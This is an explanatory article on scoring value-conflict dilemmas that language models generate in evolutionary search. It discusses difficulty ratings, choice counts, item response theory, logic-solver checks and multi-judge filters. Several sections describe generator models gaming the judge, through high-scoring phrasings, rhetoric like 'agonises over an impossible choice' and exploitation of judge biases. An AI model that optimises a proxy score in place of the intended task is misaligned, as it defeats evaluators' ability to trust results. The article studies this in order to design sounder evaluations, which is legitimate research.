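# Scoring value-conflict scenarios for evolutionary search, and how generators learn to satisfy the judge

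## What a fitness score for dilemmas has to do

A value-conflict scenario, or dilemma, is a situation in which two values support different actions. Researchers give such scenarios to language models to find out which values the models put first. Writing good scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write them. They can also use evolutionary search, in which the model writes variants of a scenario, a score ranks the variants, and the model rewrites the best ones again. The final scenarios depend heavily on the score.

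A model's answers about its own values are a poor guide to what it chooses, although asking directly would take less work. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, put 3,000 dilemmas to more than twenty models. They counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other, and used the wins to rank sixteen values. They also asked two of the models directly which of two values mattered more. For both models, the ranking from these answers correlated negatively with the ranking from choices (−0.115 for GPT-4o, −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Privacy ranked fourteenth in both models' answers and first in their choices.

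A ranking built from wins is only as good as the dilemmas that produced them. If one option is clearly better, nearly every model will pick it, and the win reflects the lopsided scenario more than the model's priorities.

### The parts of a scenario

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work on ConflictScope, a pipeline that generates value-conflict scenarios. A scenario is a 4-tuple (d, A, v1, v2), where d is a text description, A = {a1, a2} is a pair of actions of which the agent must take exactly one, and v1 and v2 are values. Each value is a function that takes the description and the two actions and returns the recommended action. The scenario is a value conflict when v1(d, A) ≠ v2(d, A).

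For example, an assistant might handle messages for a clinic where a patient has asked staff to keep his diagnosis from his family. His daughter, who is booking him a flight this week, writes to ask whether he is fit to travel. Those facts make up d. Action a1 is to decline to discuss his health, and a2 is to warn her that he shouldn't fly. Confidentiality favors a1, and preventing harm favors a2. Models disagree on cases like this. In one dilemma from Chiu and colleagues' collection, an AI writing teacher finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

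The clinic scenario doesn't say whether flying would hurt the patient. If it wouldn't, preventing harm gives no reason to tell the daughter anything. The assistant might also be able to message the patient himself, which would protect him and keep his secret. The formal definition excludes this option because A contains only two actions, but a subject model (a model under test) that answers in free text can still choose it. The definition also doesn't account for how much is at stake, so a risk of a stiff neck and a risk of death both satisfy v1 ≠ v2.

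So a tester needs something narrower than the definition, a scenario in which both values apply, no available action serves both, and neither plainly outweighs the other. Otherwise, the model's choice reveals little about its priorities.

### One generation of the search

The terms of evolutionary search come from biology. As Mouret and Clune (2015) use them in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, a candidate's fitness is its measured performance, mutation is a random change to the candidate, and selection is the choice of which candidates have offspring, usually with a bias towards the fitter ones. When the candidates are texts, one language model (the generator) can mutate them and another (the judge) can score their fitness.

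Starting from the clinic scenario, one generation might run like this:

1. The generator receives the text with an instruction to rewrite it, and returns four variants. In one, the patient has an untreated collapsed lung, which makes flying dangerous, and nobody can reach him before he boards. In another the daughter has already paid for the ticket. One keeps the facts and adds that the assistant "agonises over an impossible choice". The last moves the scene to a care home.
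2. The judge reads each variant and gives it a score.
3. The search keeps the highest-scoring variants and throws the others away.
4. The survivors become the starting texts for the next round.

The collapsed lung changes the conflict itself by introducing a real harm and removing the easy way out, while the agonising changes only the prose. The score in step 2 determines which of the two versions survives, and the generator will build on that one.

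A search that keeps only its overall winners tends to converge on a few similar candidates. Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, counters this by sorting candidates into a grid of categories and keeping the best one found so far in each cell. For dilemmas, each cell could combine a pair of values with a setting, so that a strong hospital scenario could not replace a mediocre one about tax advice. Selection within each cell would still depend on the same score.

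### From hand-written measures to a judge

Mouret and Clune's leading example was robot design, where a simulator can measure speed, height and weight. Nobody has an equally good formula for the quality of a story. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), one language model wrote new texts from a prompt containing existing ones, and another answered a yes-or-no question about whether each result was good or on topic. The log probability of that answer served as the fitness score. A further question, such as whether a story was romance or horror, determined the text's cell in the archive. Over 2,000 iterations, this search filled the archive with higher-scoring opinion pieces and stories than any of the methods it was compared with.

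Human readers were less impressed, giving average quality ratings of 4.13 to texts sampled from a fixed prompt without search, 3.90 to texts from the full method, and 3.53 to texts from a search that kept only the hundred best-scoring candidates and had no archive. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because shuffling the examples in the fixed prompt, also without search, lowered the rating to 3.50. The raters worked blind, but they were the paper's authors and some colleagues.

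The judge's scores mostly tracked human opinion, but the correlation dropped for texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspected that the generator had found phrasings that earned a high score without being good. This is the more worrying result, because a search for the highest score spends much of its time in that range.

Two years later Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, applied the idea to software, charts and instruction-following. Earlier systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve had used language models to rewrite code, but a program checked the results. Zhao and colleagues replaced that program with a judge. Their system breaks a task into requirements that the judge can mark as met or unmet, and the fitness is the share met. The two best candidates in a population of four become parents, and the generator rewrites them using the judge's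 written comments, for three rounds.

On a software benchmark, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% before the first rewrite to 61.9% after the third, while the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, which may be a difference of one task. Two of the four benchmarks used the judge agent's score as the measure of success, so the rise from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on one of them does not show whether the answers improved or only came to fit the judge better. Zhao and colleagues also showed that the judge scored the same chart consistently when noise was added to the image (an intraclass correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), though a judge can also repeat a mistake consistently. They also warn of "exploitative" solutions that cater to the judge's biases.

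When the researchers withheld the judge's comments and passed on only the number, the chart score fell from 59.85 to 54.30, so the comments helped a fair amount. A dilemma generator that received such comments would learn in plain words what the judge rewards. A list of requirements would also be harder to apply to dilemmas, because checking that "neither value plainly outweighs the other" is much harder than checking that a chart has a title.

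### The score and what it stands in for

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes R for the intended reward and R̂ for the proxy that an optimiser maximises. For a dilemma x, R(x) would be the degree to which x contains a real conflict whose resolution reveals a model's priorities. Nobody can compute R(x), so the search uses R̂(x) instead.

A fitness score has to put scenarios in the right order, but R̂ need not equal R. If R̂ = R + c for some constant c, every score is off by the same amount, which does no damage because the ranking stays the same. Errors do damage when they lift some scenarios over others, such as an extra point whenever the text mentions agony. The order has to be right among the best candidates, where the differences are small, and it has to stay right for texts unlike any that existed when somebody checked the score.

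### Filtering once and selecting many times

That last demand is much easier for a filter to meet. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 scenarios, then selected those on which twelve models' responses diverged beyond a threshold. The filter did not change the scenarios' wording. Their pipeline did rewrite each initial query to produce variants slanted towards one value or the other, but it did this before measuring disagreement, so the writing could not adapt to the score.

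A filter can still pick out a score's mistakes, and more candidates mean more mistakes to find. It is limited, however, to what the generator writes anyway. Wahi cites a bound for the simplest case, in which one draws n texts from a fixed generator and keeps the top scorer. The distribution of kept texts then differs from the generator's ordinary output by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, zero when they are identical) of at most

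ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The limit is about 3.6 for n = 100 and about 8.2 for n = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in candidates roughly doubles it.

In the evolutionary loop, each round rewrites the text from the round before. If the line about agonising earned a tenth of a point in round one, a stronger version can earn another tenth in round two. The bound for a single draw from a fixed generator no longer covers the outcome. Wahi therefore distinguishes a fixed procedure that favours the high-scoring tail of a fixed generator from repeated revision against an unchanged scorer, where gains can accumulate from call to call. Faults can accumulate too, because a flaw in the fitness function passes to every descendant. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns of this in agents that redesign themselves.

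Plant breeders have long known how powerful repeated selection is. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* (Bodnar, Schroder and Scott, 2016) describes an experiment that began in Illinois in 1896 with maize containing 4–6% oil. After 100 generations of breeding for oil, the maize contained 20%, far more than even careful sorting of the original grain could have achieved.

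Their own experiment tested selection on a stand-in. They bred maize for the brightness of an added fluorescent protein, and after three generations the selected plants were 26% brighter than unselected ones. A natural seed protein also increased, though nobody had selected for it. The two genes shared a promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on, so breeding for one protein could raise the other. It is unclear whether a dilemma score is linked as firmly to real conflict between values, and whether that link would survive many rounds of rewriting.

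### Four candidates

Four scores have a claim to the job.

- Rated difficulty is a judge's or a person's rating of how hard the choice is; *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, pursues a similar target in a single rewriting step that adds factors to make scenarios harder to decide.
- Genuineness is the degree to which both values apply, cannot both be served, and neither plainly outweighs the other; De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a logic solver to check that two duties could not be met together.
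- Model disagreement is the spread among subject models in which value their responses favour, and *AdAEM*, an algorithm that writes its own value questions, searches for questions that bring out such differences.
- Avoidance of refusals marks a scenario down, or removes it, when a model declines to engage with it.

A judge can rate difficulty and genuineness from the text alone. Measuring disagreement among subject models, or how often they refuse, requires running those models, which takes more compute. Earlier work on evolving value tests did run them. In *Raising the Bar* (2024), once the model under test easily passes most of the current questions, the generator writes new ones at the limit of what that model can pass. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search that rewards differences between models and uses a second term in its objective to keep out neutral items such as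 scientific questions. Without a term like this, a search for disagreement could collect many questions on which models differ for reasons unrelated to values.

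## Scoring how difficult the choice is

Rated difficulty is among the four scores that take less compute, because it doesn't require running a subject model. But a choice can be hard for several reasons, and only one of them helps a tester find out which value a model prioritizes.

### Five ways for a choice to be hard

Any of these changes to the clinic scenario could raise its difficulty rating:

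- Higher stakes: the patient could die on the flight, where before he risked an earache.
- Closer balance: the harm from flying now weighs about as much as the breach of confidence.
- Missing information: the assistant can't tell from the file whether his lung has healed.
- Emotional cost: the daughter writes that she lost her mother last year and couldn't bear another shock.
- Longer deliberation: the scenario now includes a clinic policy, a privacy statute and a second doctor's opinion.

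A scenario that tests priorities needs options that are closely balanced. The other four features often accompany that balance, but each can also occur when one option is plainly better.

High stakes are the easiest thing to mistake for balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the patient's confidence does 5 units of moral harm. Staying silent does 1 unit if the flight would give him an earache, 5 if it would injure him seriously, and 50 if it would almost certainly kill him. Across the three versions, the total harm at stake rises from 6 to 10 to 55, while the gap between the two options goes from 4 to 0 to 45. The injury version is the hardest because the two harms are equal. The death version is the gravest but also the easiest, since nearly everyone would warn the daughter. A judge that rates gravity would still rank the death version first, and the search would build the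 next generation from it.

Moral psychologists expect the same pattern in dilemmas about killing one person to save others. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised a set of 46 such dilemmas and grouped them by the number of people saved, from 5–10 up to thousands. They noted that choosing to kill should get easier as that number grows, unless people follow a strict rule against killing, but did not analyse this.

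Raising the stakes on both sides doesn't reliably keep the balance either. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write scenarios that paired either a mild harm with a mild good or a severe harm with a very good outcome. Eighty people rated the harms and the goods on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. The stronger wording moved the harm ratings by 1.42 points and the ratings of the good by only 0.69, though a point of harm may not weigh the same as a point of good. For their next experiment the researchers kept only mild scenarios, because severe harm can overshadow other effects.

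A choice can also be emotionally painful without being difficult. The daughter's bereavement makes bad news more painful to give, but if the flight would almost certainly kill her father, she should clearly still be told. Readers' feelings don't always match how serious a case is. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, cite a finding that about two thirds of participants were amused by the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger to his death would save five people. They link such reactions to the story's lack of realism.

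Missing information causes a different problem. If the assistant doesn't know whether the lung has healed, its silence may mean that it puts confidentiality first, or only that it thinks the lung has probably healed.

### Asking for a rating

The question "How hard is this choice, from 1 to 10?" leaves the judge to pick among these meanings. It also encourages the judge to accept the scenario's own description of the difficulty, so a line about an assistant that "agonises over an impossible choice" could raise the score by a point. The scale is also short, so once most variants score 9, the search is choosing among ties.

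Pairwise judgments can break the ties. The judge reads two scenarios and picks the harder one, so it can register small differences and doesn't have to use a scale consistently. This requires more calls, since four variants make 6 pairs and twenty make 190, and the judge should see each pair in both orders in case it favours the first. A judge that confuses gravity with difficulty will still do so when comparing pairs.

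Human ratings are the obvious check on a judge's difficulty scores, but norming studies in moral psychology, which collect average reactions to a fixed set of dilemmas, have often measured things other than difficulty. Christensen and colleagues published norms for emotional arousal, pleasantness and moral judgment. *A New Set of Moral Dilemmas* (Lotto, Manfrinati and Sarlo, 2014) reports rates of yes and no answers, decision times, moral acceptability and the emotions people felt while deciding.

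*Valence of emotions and moral decision-making* (2013) did ask participants how difficult their choices were. They said yes to 97% of non-moral choices and rated their difficulty at 1.58 on average. In impersonal moral dilemmas, where the harm typically comes about indirectly, they made the utilitarian choice (the one with the better overall outcome) 89% of the time and rated difficulty at 3.48. In personal dilemmas, where they would typically have to do the harm directly, they made it 29% of the time and rated difficulty at 4.69. Difficulty therefore rose as the split came closer to even, as it would if ratings tracked balance. But Christensen and colleagues found that directness also affects how emotional a dilemma is, so these averages can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of emotion. A 29–71 split may also come from people who disagreed with one another but each felt sure.

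Decision times depend on how much there is to read, so they are less objective than they look. Christensen and colleagues trimmed their dilemmas so that the personal and impersonal versions averaged 130 and 135 words in English. In an evolutionary search, scenarios can gain a detail or two each round, so a score that rewards slow decisions could select for long texts.

### Counting choices

Difficulty can also be measured without a rating, by giving the scenario to a subject model many times and counting how often it picks each option. Let p be the share of runs in which the model warns the daughter. A p near 0 or 1 suggests that the model finds one option clearly better, and a p near 0.5 suggests that it doesn't. This takes more model calls than a rating, but adding a line about agonising to the scenario can raise the score only if it changes what the model chooses.

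The count is noisy. With ten runs and a true p of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16, so three warnings or seven would be unremarkable. Some models also hardly vary from run to run, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four models who was to blame in everyday conflicts and measured the spread of verdicts over repeated runs with normalised entropy,

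NE = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where K = 5 is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. NE is 0 if the verdict never changes and 1 if all five are equally common. Over 15 runs on each of 200 dilemmas, it averaged 0.157 for DeepSeek V3 but only 0.043 for GPT-4.1. With a subject model as steady as GPT-4.1, most scenarios would score close to zero and the search would have little to rank.

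Testers should also swap the order of the options. A model that always takes whichever action comes first would give ten warnings in ten runs with the warning first and none in ten runs with silence first, for a pooled p of 0.5. A model that is torn between the two actions would give about five warnings in each order, and its pooled p would also be about 0.5, so the tester has to look at each order separately. A scenario whose verdict flips with the order might still be closely balanced, since a small nudge can tip a close choice, but the flip alone doesn't establish that.

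### Why an even split is informative

Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing, gives a reason to look for p = 0.5. The question-writing method in *Raising the Bar*, called GETA (generative evolving testing), builds on it. The probability that a model answers an item correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b))),

where a is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and c is its discrimination, meaning how sharply p changes as ability changes. The amount that one answer reveals about a is the item information, c²p(1 − p). It comes to 0.25c² at p = 0.5, 0.09c² at p = 0.9, and zero at p = 1, where the tester already knew what the answer would be.

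An item gives the most information when its difficulty b equals the model's ability a, so GETA sets the difficulty of the next item to its current estimate of that ability. On this view, how hard an item should be depends on the model taking the test, and harder items aren't always better. GETA also tested two automatic attack tools that don't adjust difficulty. All the models scored close to zero on the resulting items, so those items couldn't distinguish between them.

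A p of 0.5 can also come from confusion. One GETA item describes a lady who doesn't mind that a boy is shirtless and tells him he looks handsome, then asks which virtue or vice this shows. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Appropriateness", "Appreciation", "Neutral" and "Innocuous" in four tries. GETA had rated the item harder than the one before it, and after these answers it lowered its estimate of the model's ability. The answers seem better explained by a vague question than by low ability.

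In the formula, c separates a balanced scenario from a confusing one. At p = 0.5, a scenario with c = 2 has information 1. If c is 0.2, because models choose almost at random whatever their values, the information is 0.01. But a tester can estimate only p from one model's choices on one scenario. Estimating c takes several models that lean different ways. A rougher check is to write versions of the scenario with increasingly serious harm. If the model stays silent about an earache, wavers over an injury and warns the daughter about a likely death, it is responding to the conflict. If it splits evenly on all three, it is probably confused.

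### When neither answer is correct

GETA counts an answer as correct when it conforms to human values, so its *a* measures conformity. The clinic scenario has no correct answer, but the formula still works if *p* is the probability that the model warns the daughter. Then *a* is how strongly the model leans towards preventing harm over keeping confidences, and *b* is the value of *a* at which a model would be equally likely to warn her or stay silent.

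A high b then indicates a scenario that favours silence rather than a hard item. Only a model strongly inclined to prevent harm would speak up in it. An examiner can keep raising b to challenge better students, but a dilemma writer who did so would produce increasingly lopsided scenarios.

Whether a scenario is balanced also depends on the model. With c = 2, a scenario that splits one model evenly provides an information of 1 about that model. Another model whose leaning differs by one unit would choose one option 88% of the time, and the scenario would provide an information of only 0.42 about it. A search that measures difficulty on a single model will therefore breed scenarios that are difficult for that model but may be easy for others.

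### Prompts that ask for harder dilemmas

Researchers can get harder dilemmas by asking a model to write them. *MoReBench* uses a prompt to have a model rewrite a dilemma so that the choice is "very difficult to decide", while keeping the setting, the relationships and the closing question. The new version should include conflicting loyalties, professional and legal risks, effects on other people, time pressure and incomplete information. It should also be realistic, unmelodramatic and 300 to 400 words long.

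This recipe mixes several meanings of difficulty. In one rewritten scenario, a climbing team in the Himalayas can collect valuable medical data only by continuing to the summit, but its most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. The leader has minutes to decide and doesn't know how fast the climber will get worse. Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing this, since many readers would find the choice easy if the climber were certain to recover or to collapse.

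The main human checks in *MoReBench* concerned harmful content and the criteria for scoring a model's reasoning. One of them gives indirect evidence about whether the two sides of a case are balanced. For 30 cases, some experts wrote high-quality arguments for one conclusion and others wrote them for the opposite conclusion. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, so a capable writer could make a respectable case for either side, at least by those criteria. This doesn't show that the sides are evenly matched, because a skilled advocate can argue well for the worse option.

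In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a social norm and asked for a chain of five linked, escalating dilemmas. Stage 1 sets up a conflict between two values, stages 2 to 4 vary the roles, power relations or culture, and stage 5 adds urgency or a crisis with high physical or emotional stakes. Manual filtering reduced 5,000 samples to 3,302.

Their example begins with someone short of money who finds a wallet full of cash and must decide whether to return it. By stage 4, a person of doubtful honesty threatens violence unless the finder hands it over, and at stage 5 a police officer demands it. These later choices are more dramatic than the first but arguably easier. Most people would give up a stranger's wallet to avoid injury, and giving it to the police hardly compromises the finder's principles.

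The nine models that Wu and colleagues tested showed no general move towards an even split between the two values. When loyalty was one of the values, GLM-4-Air chose it about 27% of the time at step 1 and 19% at step 5, moving further from an even split. GPT-4o moved closer to one, choosing liberty about 27% of the time at step 1 and 34% at step 5. These are averages over many dilemmas, and each model could see its earlier choices, so they are weak evidence about any single step. Twelve graduate students checked the value labels on 120 dilemmas and agreed with just over 80% of them, but they did not compare the difficulty of the steps.

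GETA checks whether its generator's items match the target difficulty. At each step it generates 100 items for a model, estimates their actual difficulty and discrimination from the answers of all the models under test, and uses the ten closest to the target. Items far from the target become training data for the generator.

### How far verdicts move under irrelevant edits

Counting choices is a good measure of balance only if the choices depend on the conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each. Two reviewers read 100 of the altered versions and judged that all preserved the core conflict. In a smaller sample, the researchers kept the text the same and changed how they asked for the verdict.

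| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| None, same question asked again | 8.3% |
| Trivial detail added, removed or altered | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark added, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No verdict requested, only a free response | 55.0% |

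Trivial edits flipped verdicts no more often than asking the same question again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, flipped about a quarter of them. A generator could therefore shift p a lot by changing the narrator without changing the conflict. The format of the question matters about as much, so a scenario that splits a model evenly under one prompt may not do so under another. The 55% figure is less certain, because another model sorted the free responses into verdicts, and human annotators agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample chosen to include many ambiguous responses.

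Verdicts that nobody was at fault, or that everybody was, flipped about half the time, while verdicts against the other party flipped 9% of the time. Dilemmas whose verdicts had higher entropy over repeated runs also flipped more often, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Instability is therefore partly a sign that the case is close. But these models were assigning blame for past conduct, and the pattern may differ when a model chooses between two actions.

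As a counterpart to decision time, the researchers also looked for places where reasoning models re-checked their conclusions before answering. When one model did this on a dilemma, the others did so 85% of the time, which suggests that the dilemma was the cause. Dilemmas that prompted re-checking under all three question formats got the same verdict in only 38% of comparisons across formats, compared with 76% for dilemmas that never prompted it. But QwQ-32B, which often re-checked, was also the least stable of the reasoning models. Its long deliberation seems to have been partly a habit, and a search that rewarded long deliberation would select for whatever triggers that habit.

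### What a difficulty score can support

A judge's rating is good enough for a first filter, since it requires few resources and can probably catch scenarios in which one option is obviously right. None of this evidence shows that it can rank the remaining scenarios by difficulty, because none of it compares the judge's ratings with how evenly people or subject models split on the same texts.

The judge should be asked how balanced the options are, with a question such as "Which option has the stronger case, and by how much?" To answer, it has to name the option it favours, which makes its mistakes easier to spot. Stakes and missing facts should be scored with separate questions, so that a search can hold them steady while it looks for balance. To check whether a scenario is difficult because of a missing fact, a tester can fill in the fact each way and see whether the choice becomes easy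 both times.

For the surviving scenarios, a tester can count choices with the options in both orders and the story told by more than one narrator, then keep the scenarios where the split stays near even in every version. A scenario that passes may still allow an action that serves both values, such as messaging the patient directly, and no measure of difficulty will reliably reveal it.

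## Scoring whether the two values really conflict

A tester can also ask directly whether a scenario contains a real conflict, which requires four conditions: both values apply, no available action serves both, neither plainly outweighs the other, and the agent can serve either value by giving up the other. The clinic scenario would fail the last condition if the patient's plane had already left, because warning his daughter would come too late to prevent the harm.

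### When one duty overrides the other

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent in a moral dilemma ought to do each of two actions and can do each, but cannot do both. The entry adds that in a genuine dilemma, neither duty overrides the other. This excludes cases like one in Plato's *Republic*, where a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. He owes his friend the weapon, but his duty to protect people from harm overrides the debt. He can also fulfill both duties by returning the weapon once his friend recovers. A judge that considers only what the agent can do right now would miss that option.

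Which of two values should prevail depends on what is at stake. Keeping an important promise can matter more than preventing a mild harm, while preventing a serious harm usually matters more than keeping a trivial promise. Whether the values conflict at all also depends on the scenario. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes its conflicts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and opposed ones facing each other. The paper uses 12 opposed pairs, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), with three scenario templates for each. Opposed values are likely to conflict, but a particular story about power and universalism may still allow an action that serves both.

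"Is this a genuine moral dilemma?" is a poor question to put to a judge, because philosophers disagree about whether any exist. One argument against them rests on two principles. With O for "ought to", C for "can", ∧ for "and" and → for "implies", they are:

O(A) ∧ O(B) → O(A ∧ B)

O(A ∧ B) → C(A ∧ B)

If an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, it follows that she can do both, but in a dilemma she can't. Defenders of dilemmas reject at least one of the two principles behind this inference. Opponents can keep both principles and conclude that one duty must prevail, or that the agent only has to do one or the other. A judge that applied the opponents' view could consistently answer no to every scenario.

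Psychologists often use "dilemma" more broadly. In the chapter *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane exclude trivial trade-offs, such as missing a coffee date to help a child who has collapsed. But they include a soldier who leaves injured civilians to die because helping them would endanger his fellow soldiers and break his orders. Even if he is sure he is doing the right thing, they count it as a dilemma because there are strong moral reasons against his choice and he ought to feel torn. A judge that used this definition could pass scenarios in which nearly every model makes the same choice.

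Some dilemmas are genuine by any of these standards but still useless to a tester. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. She has the same duty to save each child, so it makes no sense to say that one duty overrides the other, and a model's choice between the children would not show how it ranks two values.

A tester should therefore ask about the four conditions separately and avoid the word "dilemma".

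### Balanced without being equal

Two values can be balanced without being exactly equal. Sometimes each option is better in some respects, and neither is obviously better overall. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that such options can be comparable but "on a par", which she describes in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her view is controversial, and many philosophers assume that comparable things can stand only in the other three relations. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that one of her arguments, which moves from easy comparisons to hard ones through a chain of small changes, is probably a version of the paradox of the heap.

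A tester can distinguish options that are exactly equal from options that are on a par by making the injury slightly worse. If keeping the secret and preventing the injury were exactly equal, this change would make preventing the injury the better choice. If they are on a par, a slightly worse injury may not be enough to do that, though a much worse one would be.

This affects the earlier check for confusion, in which a tester makes the harm more serious and watches whether the model's choices shift. A model that treats the options as on a par might split its choices evenly across a range of injuries. It would look confused if the tester tried only small changes, so the versions of the scenario should run from a trivial harm to a catastrophic one.

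### Checking the conflict with a logic solver

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues automated part of the check. They had a language model, Gemma-4 31B, find dilemmas in four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and translate each one into logic. The translation consists of a premise P, which states the facts, and two duties, D1 and D2. A solver called Z3, which works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tests whether:

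1. P ∧ D1 is satisfiable, so the agent can fulfil the first duty.
2. P ∧ D2 is satisfiable, so the agent can fulfil the second duty.
3. P ∧ D1 ∧ D2 is unsatisfiable, so the agent can't fulfil both.

Of 185 dilemmas from the novels, 156 (84%) passed, and the researchers used these to train a model to argue about ethics. They also checked a first batch of 130 synthetic dilemmas, which a model had written without drawing on a novel. Of these, 101 (77.7%) passed, 20 (15.4%) failed because the agent could fulfil both duties, and 9 (6.9%) had faulty encodings.

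To encode the collapsed-lung version of the clinic scenario, let k mean that the diagnosis stays secret, w that the assistant warns the daughter, and s that the patient stays off the plane. P contains two facts, w → ¬k (a warning reveals the secret) and s → w (he stays off the plane only if the assistant warns her). D1 is k and D2 is s. The solver can satisfy D1 by making w and s false, in which case the assistant stays silent and the patient flies. It can satisfy D2 by making s and w true and k false. But s requires w, and w rules out k, so it can't satisfy both and the scenario passes.

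The result depends on which facts the language model writes down. In the table, m means the assistant messages the patient directly, and ∨ means "or".

| Premise | What the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| w → ¬k and s → w | No way to satisfy both duties | Pass |
| w → ¬k and s → (w ∨ m) | k, s and m true, w false | Fail |
| s → w only | k, s and w all true | Fail |

In the original clinic story, the assistant may be able to reach the patient, so the second premise is the right one. If the language model leaves out the option of messaging him, it will write the first premise and the scenario will pass despite having an easy solution. The language model can also make the opposite mistake by writing the third premise, which omits the fact that a warning reveals the secret, so the solver rejects a real conflict. Something similar may have happened in the synthetic batch, where 7 of the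 20 dilemmas with compatible duties had an empty premise.

The instructions for translating the novels make passing easier. They tell the language model to make the duties mutually exclusive when possible, and suggest encoding one as X and the other as "not X". Two such duties can never both hold, regardless of the story. A high pass rate may therefore be partly due to the language model following its instructions.

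The worked example in those instructions, in which a man steals bread for a starving child, would itself fail. The premise states that he has stolen the bread, and one of his duties is not to steal it, so he can't fulfil that duty even on its own. Most of the faulty encodings in the synthetic batch are wrong for the same reason: a premise contradicts one of the duties.

The check also can't represent one duty outweighing the other, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge. If the patient risks an earache instead of a collapsed lung, the formulas stay the same and the scenario still passes. The researchers suggest weighted constraints, which a solver can break for a penalty. The units of moral harm invented in the previous section could serve as the penalties. The solver would then choose the violation with the smaller penalty, and the difference between the penalties would show how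 lopsided the scenario was. But somebody would have to set the penalties, which is the judgement the tester wanted to check.

### Asking several judges

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used language models to read the scenarios themselves. They sampled pairs of values from different parts of a 19-value version of Schwartz's circle. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini then wrote first-person requests for advice, each with two short answers that favoured different values. Three judges (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini) checked that the answers were real advice, conflicted, and were about equally defensible, and that the wording didn't favour either side.

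The judges also had to name the main value behind each answer. The researchers discarded the scenario unless that value matched one of the two they had started with. The judges scored each value 0, 0.5 or 1, and the majority score was final. The final set contains 1,501 scenarios.

Asking the judge to name the value is a good way to test whether the value applies. A judge asked "Does confidentiality apply here?" can just agree, but to name one value out of 19, it has to find the value in the text. The question about defensibility also checks whether one side plainly outweighs the other, which the solver can't do.

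These checks can still miss an option that avoids the conflict, because they compare only the two answers the generator wrote. In one scenario, a woman is exhausted from caring for the narrator's grandmother but insists she needs no help. The narrator can propose a care rota in the family group chat, which might embarrass her, or say nothing and let her struggle. The two answers conflict, and both are defensible. But the narrator could also speak to her privately first and ask what help she would accept.

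Using three judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each judge were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. The three judges and both generators are OpenAI models, so they may well share some blind spots.

In their two studies with human raters, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a correlation of 0.48 between people and a GPT-4o-mini rater on how strongly a response expressed a given value. That is moderate agreement on a task similar to naming the value behind an answer, but the studies didn't test this filter.

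A judge's priorities can also distort its view of what is defensible. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a 2012 study by Krosch and colleagues, in which people found a choice harder the more they also endorsed the values on the other side. Similarly, a judge that puts preventing harm far above privacy might rate the two as equally defensible only when the harm is mild. The surviving scenarios would then contain mostly mild harms, and subject models would choose privacy more often than they would have otherwise. Using several judges with different priorities would reduce this problem, and a tester can find such judges by first running candidates on a few dilemmas.

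### Ways out that the scenario doesn't list

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied what happens when a dilemma offers more than two actions. They used 307 dilemmas, about half drawn from film plots and half adapted from Chiu and colleagues' collection, and added a compromise and a reframing to each. The compromise keeps at least one core aim from each side. The reframing changes the conflict by introducing a new principle, an overlooked person or group, or a different time frame. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and fifteen language models then judged each dilemma.

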